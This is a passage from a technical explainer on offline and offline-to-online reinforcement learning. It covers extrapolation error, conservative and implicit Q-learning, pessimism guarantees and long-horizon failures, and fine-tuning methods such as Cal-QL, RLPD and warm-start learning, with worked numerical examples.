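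Retraining on those records would strengthen the prediction. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises this concern about systems that learn from the outcomes of their own decisions, and suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This requires recording which decisions the system affected, and it leaves less data to learn from. If the model chooses every story on a news page, there may be no unaffected outcomes.

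## Learning a policy from logs alone

Choosing the policy that looks best in a log favours policies whose value is overestimated by chance, as Li found with simple rules for treating customers. The effect is stronger in tasks with many steps, because the usual offline reinforcement learning algorithms repeat this kind of choice in every update.

### The critic and its errors

A critic is a learned estimate of the future reward that follows an action in a situation. The exact quantity, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state:

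$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[Q^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\right].$$

Q-learning turns this equation into an update. For each recorded transition $(s, a, r, s')$, it moves the critic by a small step $\eta$ towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, Q(s,a) + \eta \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right).$$

Because of the maximum, the critic estimates the value of the best policy rather than the logging policy. The target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets the algorithm combine parts of different runs. If one run goes from A to B and another goes from B to a reward at C, the updates carry that reward back to A, even though no logged run went from A to C. The formula doesn't depend on how $a$ was chosen, so Q-learning needs no logged probabilities.

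However, the maximum covers every action in $s'$, including actions that nobody took there. A neural network estimates values for those actions too, and the logs contain no data to correct them. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 too high on average. The update adds that error to the value of the previous state, and later updates carry it further back.

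Fujimoto, Meger and Precup coined the term extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs missing from the data. A learner that can act will try an action whose value it overestimates, get a lower reward than predicted and reduce its estimate. An offline learner can't try the action, so it can't correct the estimate this way.

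Actions with only a few records cause a similar problem. If the true click rate of the news page's quiz were 20%, it would still get at least three clicks in four visits about 2.7% of the time. With a hundred such items, each shown four times, the chance that at least one would get three or more clicks is 94%.

### Learners that share data but don't act

Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated one-legged robot. DDPG trains a critic together with a policy network that learns to choose the actions with the highest critic values. They trained offline learners on three kinds of data:

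- All one million steps from another learner's training, with a lot of random noise in its actions for variety.
- A log shared by two learners that trained at the same time, only one of which controlled the robot.
- One million steps from a fully trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the policy that controlled the robot. The comparison is clearest with the shared log, because both learners used the same algorithm and data, yet the offline one did worse in every trial. With the expert's data, the offline learner soon chose actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on several Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse offline than both an online learner and the logging policy.

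Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why agents that learn only from logged data can fail. Their experiment was modeled on a 1963 psychology study in which two young animals saw the same scenes, but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision. An active learner played an Atari game, while a passive learner with the same architecture trained on the same batches of data in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive learner generally failed. After 100 million steps, the two learners' top-ranked actions differed in more than 75% of states on average.

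Bootstrapping makes the passive learner's problem worse, but it isn't the root cause. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by training the passive learner on the same targets as the active learner. The passive learner stopped overestimating, but it still failed in all but the easiest games.

In a harder test, they copied a trained network, froze one copy and let it play, and trained the other on the resulting data. The second copy started with a good policy and learned from data generated by that same policy, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when they replaced Q-learning with ordinary regression on the total rewards that followed the recorded actions, a method that uses neither bootstrapping nor a maximum over actions.

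Their explanation is that data from a good policy contain few examples of the actions it doesn't prefer. The same network weights produce the values of common and rare actions, so training on the common ones can also shift the values of the rare ones. A small error in those values is enough to change which action has the highest value. Training for longer on the same data made the passive learner worse.

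The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive learner's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. An offline learner can't collect such data, so its designers have to control how it uses actions with little or no support in the log.

### Staying near the logged actions

Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the maximum to actions that appear in the log $\mathcal{D}$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, Q(s,a) + \eta \left(r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\right).$$

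If an action always has the same result in a given state and the log consists of complete runs, this update provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, and that policy does at least as well as the logging policy from any recorded state. The proof doesn't extend to environments with random results, where one record of an action captures only one of its possible results.

A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the practical version, BCQ, uses a generative model to propose $n$ actions like those in the log. It adjusts each action by at most $\Phi$ and takes the one with the highest critic value. This is close to behaviour cloning with one proposal and no adjustment, and approaches Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited. BCQ was the only method tested that always matched or beat the logging policy, although cloning did better than BCQ on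 the expert's data. When the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily otherwise, BCQ did much better than that expert.

A simpler method adds a penalty to the policy's objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s, \pi(s)) - \alpha \,\lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2\right].$$

The larger $\alpha$ is, the closer the policy stays to the recorded actions. This penalty is easy to implement, but squared distance can be a poor measure of similarity. If half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action with the smallest average squared distance from theirs is to drive straight into the obstacle. BCQ avoids this because its generative model can propose left and right separately.

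### Lowering the value of unsupported actions

Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the critic instead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, describe it as lowering the estimated values of actions with poor support in the data. A common form minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)\right] + \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\right],$$

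where $y$ is the Bellman target and $\pi_0$ is the logging policy. The last term is the ordinary training loss. The logarithm is a smooth version of the highest value in the state, so minimising it lowers the actions that the critic values most. The subtracted sum raises recorded actions in proportion to how often they occur. An action with a high value and few records therefore loses the most.

The news page has only one step, so $y$ is simply the reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives

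$$Q(a) = \hat r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - 1\right), \qquad p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}},$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the recorded click rate. Even with $\alpha = 0.001$, the quiz falls from 0.75 to 0.03, while calm and alarming stories stay at about 0.20 and 0.30.

This correction depends on the quiz's share of the log, not on the number of quizzes. A log a thousand times as long, with 4,000 quizzes, would give the same 0.03 at the same $\alpha$, even though a 75% click rate would then be reliable. An engineer has to choose $\alpha$ to suit the data, which is difficult without a live test.

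### Training the critic on recorded actions only

Implicit Q-learning, which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in 2021, never uses the critic's value for an unrecorded action as a training target. It trains a second network, $V(s)$, to estimate the value of a state, and uses two losses:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[w \,(Q(s,a) - V(s))^2\right], \qquad L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\right].$$

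The weight $w$ is $\kappa$ when $Q(s,a)$ is above $V(s)$ and $1-\kappa$ when it is below. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions, with values 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, $V$ is their average, 0.5. With $\kappa = 0.9$, values above $V$ count nine times as much as values below it, and $V$ rises to 0.9. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action, so $V$ can replace the maximum in the target.

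Implicit Q-learning also needs a constraint on the policy, because a critic trained only on recorded actions can still lead the policy to choose a bad action, as the regression test by Ostrovski and colleagues showed. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy to maximise the critic's value plus $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which keeps the recorded actions probable. Without such a constraint, implicit Q-learning would choose the quiz, because the quiz appears in the log with a click rate of 0.75.

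### Penalising an uncertain model

An engineer can also use the log to learn a model of the environment and train the policy inside that model. The policy may then exploit the model's errors. Several methods from 2020 discourage this by replacing the predicted reward $\hat r(s,a)$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A common choice for $u$ is the disagreement among several models trained on the same log. The penalty makes simulated visits to unfamiliar situations less attractive.

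Models trained on the same data can also agree and all be wrong. If the shop's log never contains two empty mornings in a row, every model may predict that customers will keep coming on the second.

### What pessimism guarantees

Pessimism means scoring an action by a cautious low estimate when the data say little about it. Its guarantee is easiest to see in a task with one step. Let $\bar r(a)$ be the true average reward of an action and $\hat r(a)$ its estimate, and suppose the estimate is never off by more than a margin $b(a)$. A pessimistic learner chooses the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat r(a) - b(a)$. For any other action $a^*$,

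$$\bar r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - b(a^*) \;\ge\; \bar r(a^*) - 2b(a^*).$$

So the learner loses at most $2b(a^*)$ compared with $a^*$, however poorly the log covers the other actions. A learner that chose the action with the highest estimate could lose up to $b(a^*) + b(\hat a)$, and $\hat a$, the action it chose, would often have a large margin.

A similar result holds for a task with many steps. If $b(s,a)$ bounds the error in each Bellman target and there is no discounting, then

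$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2 \sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[b(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The expectation covers only the states and actions that $\pi^*$ produces, so the log needs to cover only one good policy. If the log covers only a mediocre policy, the bound guarantees little more than mediocre performance. The bound also requires valid margins, which engineers can compute for a small table of states or for some simple models. For large neural networks they use rough substitutes, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

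### The quiz and the alarming stories

If visits are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid margin for the news page. For an item shown $n$ times, the true click rate is at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/0.05)/(2n)}$ below the recorded rate, with probability at least 95%.

| Item | Times shown | Recorded click rate | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Calm story | 9,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
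| Alarming story | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

A learner that used only the recorded rates would show the quiz on every visit, whereas a pessimistic learner always shows an alarming story. Each lower bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong. If the owner wants 95% confidence in all three together, the bounds fall to 0.03, 0.18 and 0.25, and their order stays the same. The quiz would not need many more visits to be chosen, since six clicks in eight visits would give it a lower bound of 0.32.

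A pessimistic method rejects the quiz because the log has little data on it, but its margins cover only sampling error. If the editor ran alarming stories mostly when there was big news, their true click rate could be the 14.5% calculated earlier, well below the supposed lower bound of 26%. The margins also don't account for readers tiring of alarming stories. A longer log with the same mix of stories would only raise the lower bound for alarming stories toward 30%.

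Many methods that stay near the logged actions approximate the policy $\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{\tau Q(a)}$, given in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). With $\tau = 10$ and the recorded click rates as values, the page would show calm stories on 71% of visits, alarming ones on 21% and the quiz on 8%. That is much less alarm than the pessimistic policy shows, so readers' experience would stay closer to what was logged. But the quiz's share would still rise from 0.04% to 8% based on three clicks.

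### Long tasks

Park and colleagues tested whether much larger logs would be enough. They generated up to one billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. In the hardest task, a robot arm moves eight cubes to specified positions. Park and colleagues replaced camera images with exact measurements and made sure the data covered the actions needed, so that poor coverage would not explain a failure.

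None of the four standard methods tested, which included behavioral cloning and implicit Q-learning, solved all the tasks. They generally did well with two cubes, but all four failed completely with eight. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times as many as before, took eight days to train and still didn't master the tasks.

Park and colleagues attribute the failures to the length of the tasks. They tested this in a simulated combination lock, a chain of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The right action moves the learner one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared a version of Q-learning that bootstrapped after every step with one that bootstrapped after every 64 steps. Both had similar training errors, but the one-step version's value estimates were much further from the true values, especially in states far from the goal.

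Xu and colleagues show why a low training error can hide a large value error. Let $e_t$ be the amount by which the critic misses its own target at step $t$. On a fixed path with a known final value, the error at the start is exactly

$$\epsilon_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e_t.$$

If the typical miss is 0.1 and the misses are independent, the typical error over 4,000 steps is $0.1 \times \sqrt{4000}$, or about 6.3. If the misses are all in the same direction, the error is 400. On a similar lock, the one-step error grew by three orders of magnitude between 512 and 4,096 states. Independent misses of a constant size would have increased it by a factor of only 2.8, so the misses must have grown or tended to be in the same direction.

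Bootstrapping less often means fewer errors accumulate. An $n$-step target adds the next $n$ recorded rewards before it uses the critic's estimate. In tests by Park and colleagues, this helped the same network make better use of additional data on many tasks. Their method, SHARSA, also shortens the policy's horizon. It proposes 32 intermediate goals, each 25 or 50 steps ahead, and uses a critic to pick one. A cloned policy then chooses the actions to reach it. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered all four, even with a billion transitions.

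However, longer targets include the logging policy's mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that the 64-step version failed when only 0.2% of the actions after the first in each recorded segment were wrong. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can also discard information needed to identify the best policy, and that more data would not restore it. Long tasks affect the policy as well as the critic. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) finds that the policy's actions become less sensitive to the goal as the horizon grows.

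Xu and colleagues sample several actions from a clone of the logging policy. They extend a target past the next recorded action only if the critic values that action at least as highly as the best of the samples. In their tests, 77% of targets stopped after one step, and none went beyond six. After offline training alone, the method succeeded in 40% of attempts on average across six groups of simulated tasks, compared with 34% and 21% for two other recent methods. Success ranged from 93% on one group of robot-arm tasks to 1% in the largest maze for a four-legged robot. A further million training steps, in which the policy could act, raised the average to 74%.

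## Continuing to train a policy after offline learning

Many policies keep learning after offline training, as those of Xu and colleagues did. Researchers call this two-stage approach offline-to-online reinforcement learning and its second stage fine-tuning. Once a policy can act, it can test the overestimated action values that an offline learner cannot correct.

In many tests, though, the policy gets worse as soon as fine-tuning begins. This defeats much of the purpose of offline training, which people choose in order to avoid running bad policies. Cumulative regret measures the cost by adding up the shortfall against the best policy over $K$ rounds of acting:

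$$\text{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\right].$$

Over 100 rounds, a policy that gets 0.5 less reward per round than the best policy for 40 rounds and then matches it has a regret of 20. A policy that gets 0.15 less in every round has a regret of only 15, even though it ends up worse.

### Why performance drops

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned policies from four offline methods on a simulated task. A robot had to pick up an object and place it, with a distracting object nearby, and was rewarded only for success. All four policies started with a normalised return of about 0.5. Three improved slowly, but the policy from conservative Q-learning first got worse, then needed a large amount of interaction to return to its starting level.

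After offline training, the critic's values were far below the true returns, and the policy recovered while they rose to the right range. Conservative training may rank actions well but give all of them values lower than the return any real policy would get. Fine-tuning then corrects some of these values before others.

Suppose grip A succeeds 60% of the time and grip B 30%, but the critic values them at 0.10 and 0.05. The arm tries B while exploring, and the critic raises B's value to about 0.30. If A's value is still below B's, the policy switches to B and its success rate halves.

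Low values can also spread to states that the critic had valued about correctly. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "downward spiral". Suppose the policy moves from a state that the log covers well to one that it barely covers, and both have a true value of 0.8. After conservative training, the critic values them at 0.7 and 0.2. With no reward on the way and no discounting, the training target for the move is 0.2, so the update lowers the first state's value from 0.7 toward 0.2. Later updates do the same to the states before it, and the policy changes before the values recover.

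Zhou and colleagues distinguish unlearning, a drop in performance from which the policy may recover, from forgetting, which destroys so much of the earlier training that recovery is nearly impossible. They showed both on a simulated kitchen task by fine-tuning only on new data. Policies trained with conservative or implicit Q-learning fell to almost no successes and stayed there. A policy trained with Cal-QL, Nakamoto and colleagues' method, recovered but struggled to get beyond its starting level.

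They then varied the share of logged data in each training batch from 0 to 25%. The critic's error on the logged transitions grew more when the share was smaller. Its error on new data stayed small throughout, so an engineer monitoring only that error would have missed the problem.

### A floor under the critic's values

Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, stops the conservative penalty from pushing values too low. It needs a reference policy $\mu$, normally the logging policy, whose value $V^\mu(s)$ is easy to estimate. The engineer can add up the rewards that followed state $s$ in the log, which requires no bootstrapping. A critic is calibrated if, in every logged state,

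$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] \ge V^\mu(s).$$

The penalty in conservative Q-learning lowers the values of the policy's own actions and raises those of recorded actions. Cal-QL changes only the part that lowers values, where it replaces $Q(s,a)$ with

$$\max\{V^\mu(s),\; Q(s,a)\}.$$

While $Q(s,a)$ is above the floor, the penalty lowers it as before. Below the floor, the maximum equals $V^\mu(s)$, which doesn't depend on the critic, so the penalty no longer lowers $Q(s,a)$. The change takes one line of code.

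If the logged attempts succeeded 40% of the time, the floor under grip A is 0.40, so grip B, which succeeds 30% of the time, can't overtake it. A third grip that succeeds 50% of the time still could. The floor therefore protects against actions worse than the reference policy, but less well when the logged attempts rarely succeeded.

Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL beat the best earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks, in some cases by 30 to 40%. During fine-tuning, Cal-QL continues to train on a mixture of logs and new data and keeps its penalty. Zhou and colleagues found that this prevents an early collapse but slows later improvement.

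### Starting again with the logs in hand

Some policies learn faster if the engineer discards the offline training and starts with a new network. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning with training a new network that has access to the same logs. The new network did better from the beginning in one example, and in another it started behind the fine-tuned policy but overtook it.

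The best-known method of this kind is RLPD, short for reinforcement learning with prior data, which Philip Ball and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023). It starts with random weights and an ordinary online algorithm, and makes three changes:

- Half of each training batch comes from the logs and half from the learner's own experience.
- The learner makes several updates for every step it takes in the environment.
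- The critic uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size.

Equal sampling gives new experience a large influence from the start. With a million logged transitions and 5,000 new ones, uniform sampling would fill only 0.5% of each batch with new data. RLPD fills half of each batch with new data, so each new transition appears 200 times as often as each logged one.

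Layer normalisation limits how highly the critic can value an unfamiliar action, because the size of the critic's output then depends mainly on the weights of its last layer. RLPD adds no penalty for choosing actions outside the logged data, so the policy can still try unfamiliar actions, and the results correct the critic.

Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on 30 tasks and improved on earlier work by up to 2.5 times. The exact share of logged data in the training mix mattered little. On one walking task, a mix with one quarter logged data gave slightly better final performance than one with half, but on tasks with rare rewards the smaller share made learning slower and less consistent. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training physical robots, uses RLPD partly because it is simple to debug.

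The drawback is that a network with random weights controls the system at first. This may be acceptable for a robot in a padded enclosure, but a hospital couldn't allow it. Nakamoto and colleagues make the same objection to methods that only place logs in an online learner's memory.

### Why logs and new data complement each other

RLPD doesn't use pessimism, although an offline learner with the same critic would need it. The theory of hybrid reinforcement learning, which studies learners that have logged data and can also act, explains the difference. *Hybrid RL* (2022), by Yuda Song and colleagues, presents a simple algorithm called Hy-Q, whose policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value. In each round, Hy-Q collects one new transition for each time step, then refits the critic by least squares to the logs and all the new data, working back from the last time step.

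Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the amount by which the critic's value for an action falls below its training target:

$$\delta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right] - Q(s,a).$$

If $\pi_Q$ is the policy that takes the highest-valued action, then without discounting

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q) \;\le\; \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\delta(s_t,a_t)\right] \;-\; \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_Q}\left[\delta(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

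This follows from comparing each policy's return with the value the critic gives to $\pi_Q$'s first action, which is at least as high as the value it gives to $\pi^*$'s first action. Expanding each gap step by step along the corresponding policy's run then gives the two sums.

The sum over $\pi^*$ is large if the critic undervalues the steps a good policy would take. Logs that cover one good policy keep this sum small. The sum over $\pi_Q$ is large if the critic overvalues the steps the learner's own policy takes. An offline learner may have no data on those steps, so it has to estimate their value cautiously. A hybrid learner collects this data in every round and can correct the overestimate.

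Each correction to the critic may lead the policy to new states or actions, where the critic makes another error. Guarantees of this kind therefore also require an environment simple enough that the learner eventually stops encountering new kinds of error.

Nakamoto and colleagues use this theory to analyse Cal-QL. Their regret bound depends on how large a critic's errors on another policy's path can be relative to its errors on the logs, in the worst case over all critics the method might learn. The floor rules out critics with values below $Q^\mu$, which leaves fewer critics to consider, so calibration can't worsen this part of the bound and may improve it.

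*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) proves that combining logs with interaction can take fewer samples than using either alone, in problems small enough to list every state. Intuitively, the learner can focus its own exploration on the parts of the problem that the logs leave out.

### Warming up with a frozen policy

Zhou and colleagues wanted to keep the offline policy but drop the logs, because repeated training on a very large log is slow and expensive. Their method, warm-start reinforcement learning, has four steps:

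1. Train a policy and a critic offline, usually with Cal-QL.
2. Freeze both, let the policy act for 5,000 steps and store the results.
3. Discard the logs.
4. Train the policy and the critic with an ordinary online algorithm and no conservative penalty.

During the warm-up, the policy can't change in response to the critic's errors. When training resumes, the first batches already contain many of the states the policy reaches and the rewards that follow. The critic can correct its values on this data instead of the few transitions it would have if training resumed immediately. The online stage uses ten critics, layer normalisation and four updates per step.

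In tests without logs, warm-start learning greatly outperformed every earlier method Zhou and colleagues tried. They report that it also learned faster and reached higher performance than methods that kept the logs. The method is simple, but its results suggest that much of the logs' benefit to fine-tuning was protection during the first few thousand steps.

### Replacing the critic

Shin and colleagues keep the old critic and add a second one, which they train before fine-tuning. After ordinary offline training, the frozen policy collects some new data. The new critic then trains on both the logs and this data, while the policy and the old critic stay fixed.

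Each simpler choice has a drawback. A new critic with random weights would disrupt the policy early in fine-tuning. One trained only on the logs would closely resemble the old critic, and one trained only on the frozen policy's data might fail as the policy changed. Shin and colleagues therefore minimise

$$L_{\text{off}}(\psi) + L_{\text{on}}\left(\psi - \eta \nabla L_{\text{off}}(\psi)\right),$$

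where $\psi$ stands for the critic's weights, $\eta$ is a step size, and the two losses measure its errors on the logs and the new data. The second term takes a trial step that improves the fit to the logs and then measures the error on the new data. This favours weights from which further learning also helps with the data the policy is now producing.

During fine-tuning, both critics keep learning, and the policy maximises a weighted average of their values:

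$$(1-\kappa)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \kappa\,Q_{\text{new}}(s,a).$$

The method improved the performance of the algorithms it was added to by 30% on average. On nine data sets of simulated movement, it scored 104 on average, compared with 96 for the best of seven other methods and 65 for Cal-QL. It had the highest score on six of the nine, but at least one simpler method did better on the other three, which were all for the same running robot.

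In *Critic-Free Pretraining* (August 2026), Li and colleagues go further and train no critic during offline pretraining. They clone the logged actions to get a policy, then briefly warm up a new critic on the logs, using only 0.5% of the training steps. Many logs consist mostly of failed attempts, and they argue that training a critic on such logs for long leaves its values too low for the improving policy.

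On a simulated puzzle, this change raised one algorithm's final success rate from under 40% to about 70%. On three other robot tasks, most algorithms did about as well with it as without it. Li and colleagues also built a grid of 16 states in which a fresh critic ended up closer to the true values than an inherited one. They deliberately made the logged values misleading, so this example shows how an inherited critic can do harm but not how often it does.

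### Changing over gradually

All these methods switch abruptly from one training objective to another. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, blend the offline objective $L_{\text{off}}$ into the online one $L_{\text{on}}$ instead:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{off}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{on}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 at the start of fine-tuning. The offline part then disappears, so unlike a permanent penalty, it can't hold the policy back later. Patil and colleagues tested this on three groups of simulated tasks, with five runs per task. It had the best overall score in a comparison that included Cal-QL and the method with two critics, leading in two groups and performing competitively in the third. They also tested the idea on language models, which go through a similar change when engineers fine-tune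 them.

The mixture of old and new data can also change gradually. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lee and Park, 2026) samples a recorded run more often if the current policy would probably take the same actions. In the simplest setting, each run's weight is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current policy assigns to the run's actions. If this mean is 0.5 for one run and 0.1 for another, the learner draws each transition from the first run five times as often as each transition from the second.

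The geometric mean avoids the extreme values that importance weights reach over long runs, but it doesn't correct the data to match the new policy. It also leaves out how often the policy visits each state. Song and colleagues added the method to three existing algorithms and report smaller early drops and better final performance.

### Three regimes

RLPD discards the offline policy and keeps the logs, while warm-start learning does the opposite. Each has outperformed the other by a wide margin. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple rule for predicting which method will do better, which is to keep the offline policy if it performs better than the behavior recorded in the logs, and otherwise to keep the logs.

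They measure the logs by their average return, $J(\pi_{\mathcal{D}})$, and the offline policy by its own return, $J(\pi_0)$. The higher of the two is the prior, $J^*_{\text{off}}$. If fine-tuning produces policies $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_N$, the best of them satisfies

$$\max_n J(\pi_n) = J^*_{\text{off}} + \underbrace{\left(\min_n J(\pi_n) - J^*_{\text{off}}\right)}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{\left(\max_n J(\pi_n) - \min_n J(\pi_n)\right)}_{\text{plasticity}}.$$

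Stability is the worst drop below the prior, expressed as zero or a negative number. Plasticity is the difference between the worst and best performance. If the prior is 0.6 and the policy falls to 0.2 before climbing to 0.9, stability is −0.4 and plasticity is 0.7. The prior, stability and plasticity add up to the best performance by definition, because the worst performance cancels out, so the equation can't explain why a method works. Plasticity can look high because a policy collapsed before it recovered. The testable part is the rule about what to keep.

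#### The test

Li and colleagues combined 21 data sets with three ways of training a policy offline and ran each of the 63 settings with 10 random seeds. The tasks covered walking, mazes, a robot hand and a kitchen. The researchers classed the policy and the logs as comparable if their returns differed by less than 0.05 on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance, and used a statistical test to allow for noise.

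For each setting, the study compared the better of two policy-centred methods with the better of two data-centred methods. The policy-centred methods fine-tuned the offline policy without the logs, using either a warm-up of 5,000 steps or the original offline penalty. The data-centred methods drew half of each batch from the logs, and either kept the offline network or reset it to random weights, as RLPD does.

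| Result after fine-tuning | Policy better than logs | Comparable | Logs better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-centred method won | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No significant difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Data-centred method won | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule predicted the result correctly in 45 of the 63 settings (71%). In 15, it predicted a winner where there was no significant difference, or a tie where one group won. In the remaining 3, it predicted the wrong winner. Always predicting a win for the policy-centred group would have been correct in 27 settings.

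The predicted tie occurred in only 2 of 8 comparable settings, although the two groups differed by less than 0.1 in 6 of the 8. The rule's score also depends on the margin. It was right in 46 settings and reversed in 5 with no margin, compared with 37 and 2 with a margin of 0.1. Reversals were rare at every margin, but the 63 settings share 21 data sets, so they are not fully independent tests.

The rule did worse with other ways of comparing the policy with the logs. When Li and colleagues used the critic's values instead of actual returns, the rule was right in 51% of settings and reversed in 30%. This fits evidence that an offline critic's values are often on the wrong scale.

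#### Why each method wins

Average returns explain why warm-start learning outperformed RLPD in one large maze. The logged runs reached the goal 10.5% of the time, while a policy trained on them with Cal-QL reached it 24.7% of the time. Discarding the logs lost little because the policy's own runs supplied more successes.

In a task where a simulated hand moves a ball, all 36 logged runs were successful, but the Cal-QL policy succeeded only 1% of the time, so a warm-up with this policy records almost only failures. RLPD fills half of every training batch with the successful logged runs, and it easily outperformed the warm-up approach.

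The training method can determine whether a policy scores higher or lower than the data it learned from. On one set of kitchen data, the logs averaged 0.59, while Cal-QL produced a policy that scored 0.76 and behaviour cloning produced one that scored 0.22. An engineer should therefore keep the policy after training with Cal-QL, but keep the logs after behaviour cloning.

Li and colleagues also tracked the critic during warm-start fine-tuning in two representative settings. In the setting where the policy was better than the logged data, the critic's training loss on that data peaked near 100. In the setting where the logged data was better, the loss exceeded 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps and the critic's values diverged.

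The table shows average results after 500,000 steps. The gain is the best performance minus the prior. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Method | Regime | Stability | Plasticity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, no logs | Policy better | −0.39 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Half logs, network reset | Policy better | −0.62 | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Half logs, offline penalty | Policy better | −0.12 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
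| Warm-up, no logs | Logs better | −0.68 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Half logs, network reset | Logs better | −0.77 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Half logs, offline penalty | Logs better | −0.61 | 0.44 | −0.17 |

Combining logs with the offline penalty gave the smallest drops but also limited improvement. Resetting the network allowed the largest improvement but caused the deepest drop. The best choice also depends on how long training can run. After only 50,000 steps in the settings where the policy was better, the reset network was still 0.03 below the prior, while the warm-up had gained 0.17. Results varied so much between settings that none of these averages reliably predicts the result for a particular task.

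The rule is easiest to apply where trials are easy to run. An engineer can calculate the average return directly from the logs, but measuring the policy's return means running it or estimating its performance from the logs. The average also doesn't measure coverage, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a log with a low average return may still contain useful states and actions.

### A robot arm

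*FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a short period of fine-tuning can achieve on a physical robot. The experiment starts from a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. A Franka robot arm learned six tasks, with 50 demonstrations for each.

The method first trains a critic with Cal-QL and a policy that partly imitates the demonstrations. The policy then attempts the task on a robot arm, and both networks continue training online. Half of each batch comes from these attempts and half from a collection of demonstrations and successful attempts. For states from its own attempts, the policy proposes 20 actions. If the critic values the recorded action at least as highly as the average of these proposals, the policy learns from the recorded action. Otherwise, it learns from the proposals that score at least as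 high as that average.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | Before online stage | After online stage | Online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 35% | 45% | 90% | 40 min |
| Open a drawer | 35% | 55% | 100% | 20 min |
| Insert a USB plug | 75% | 60% | 100% | 20 min |
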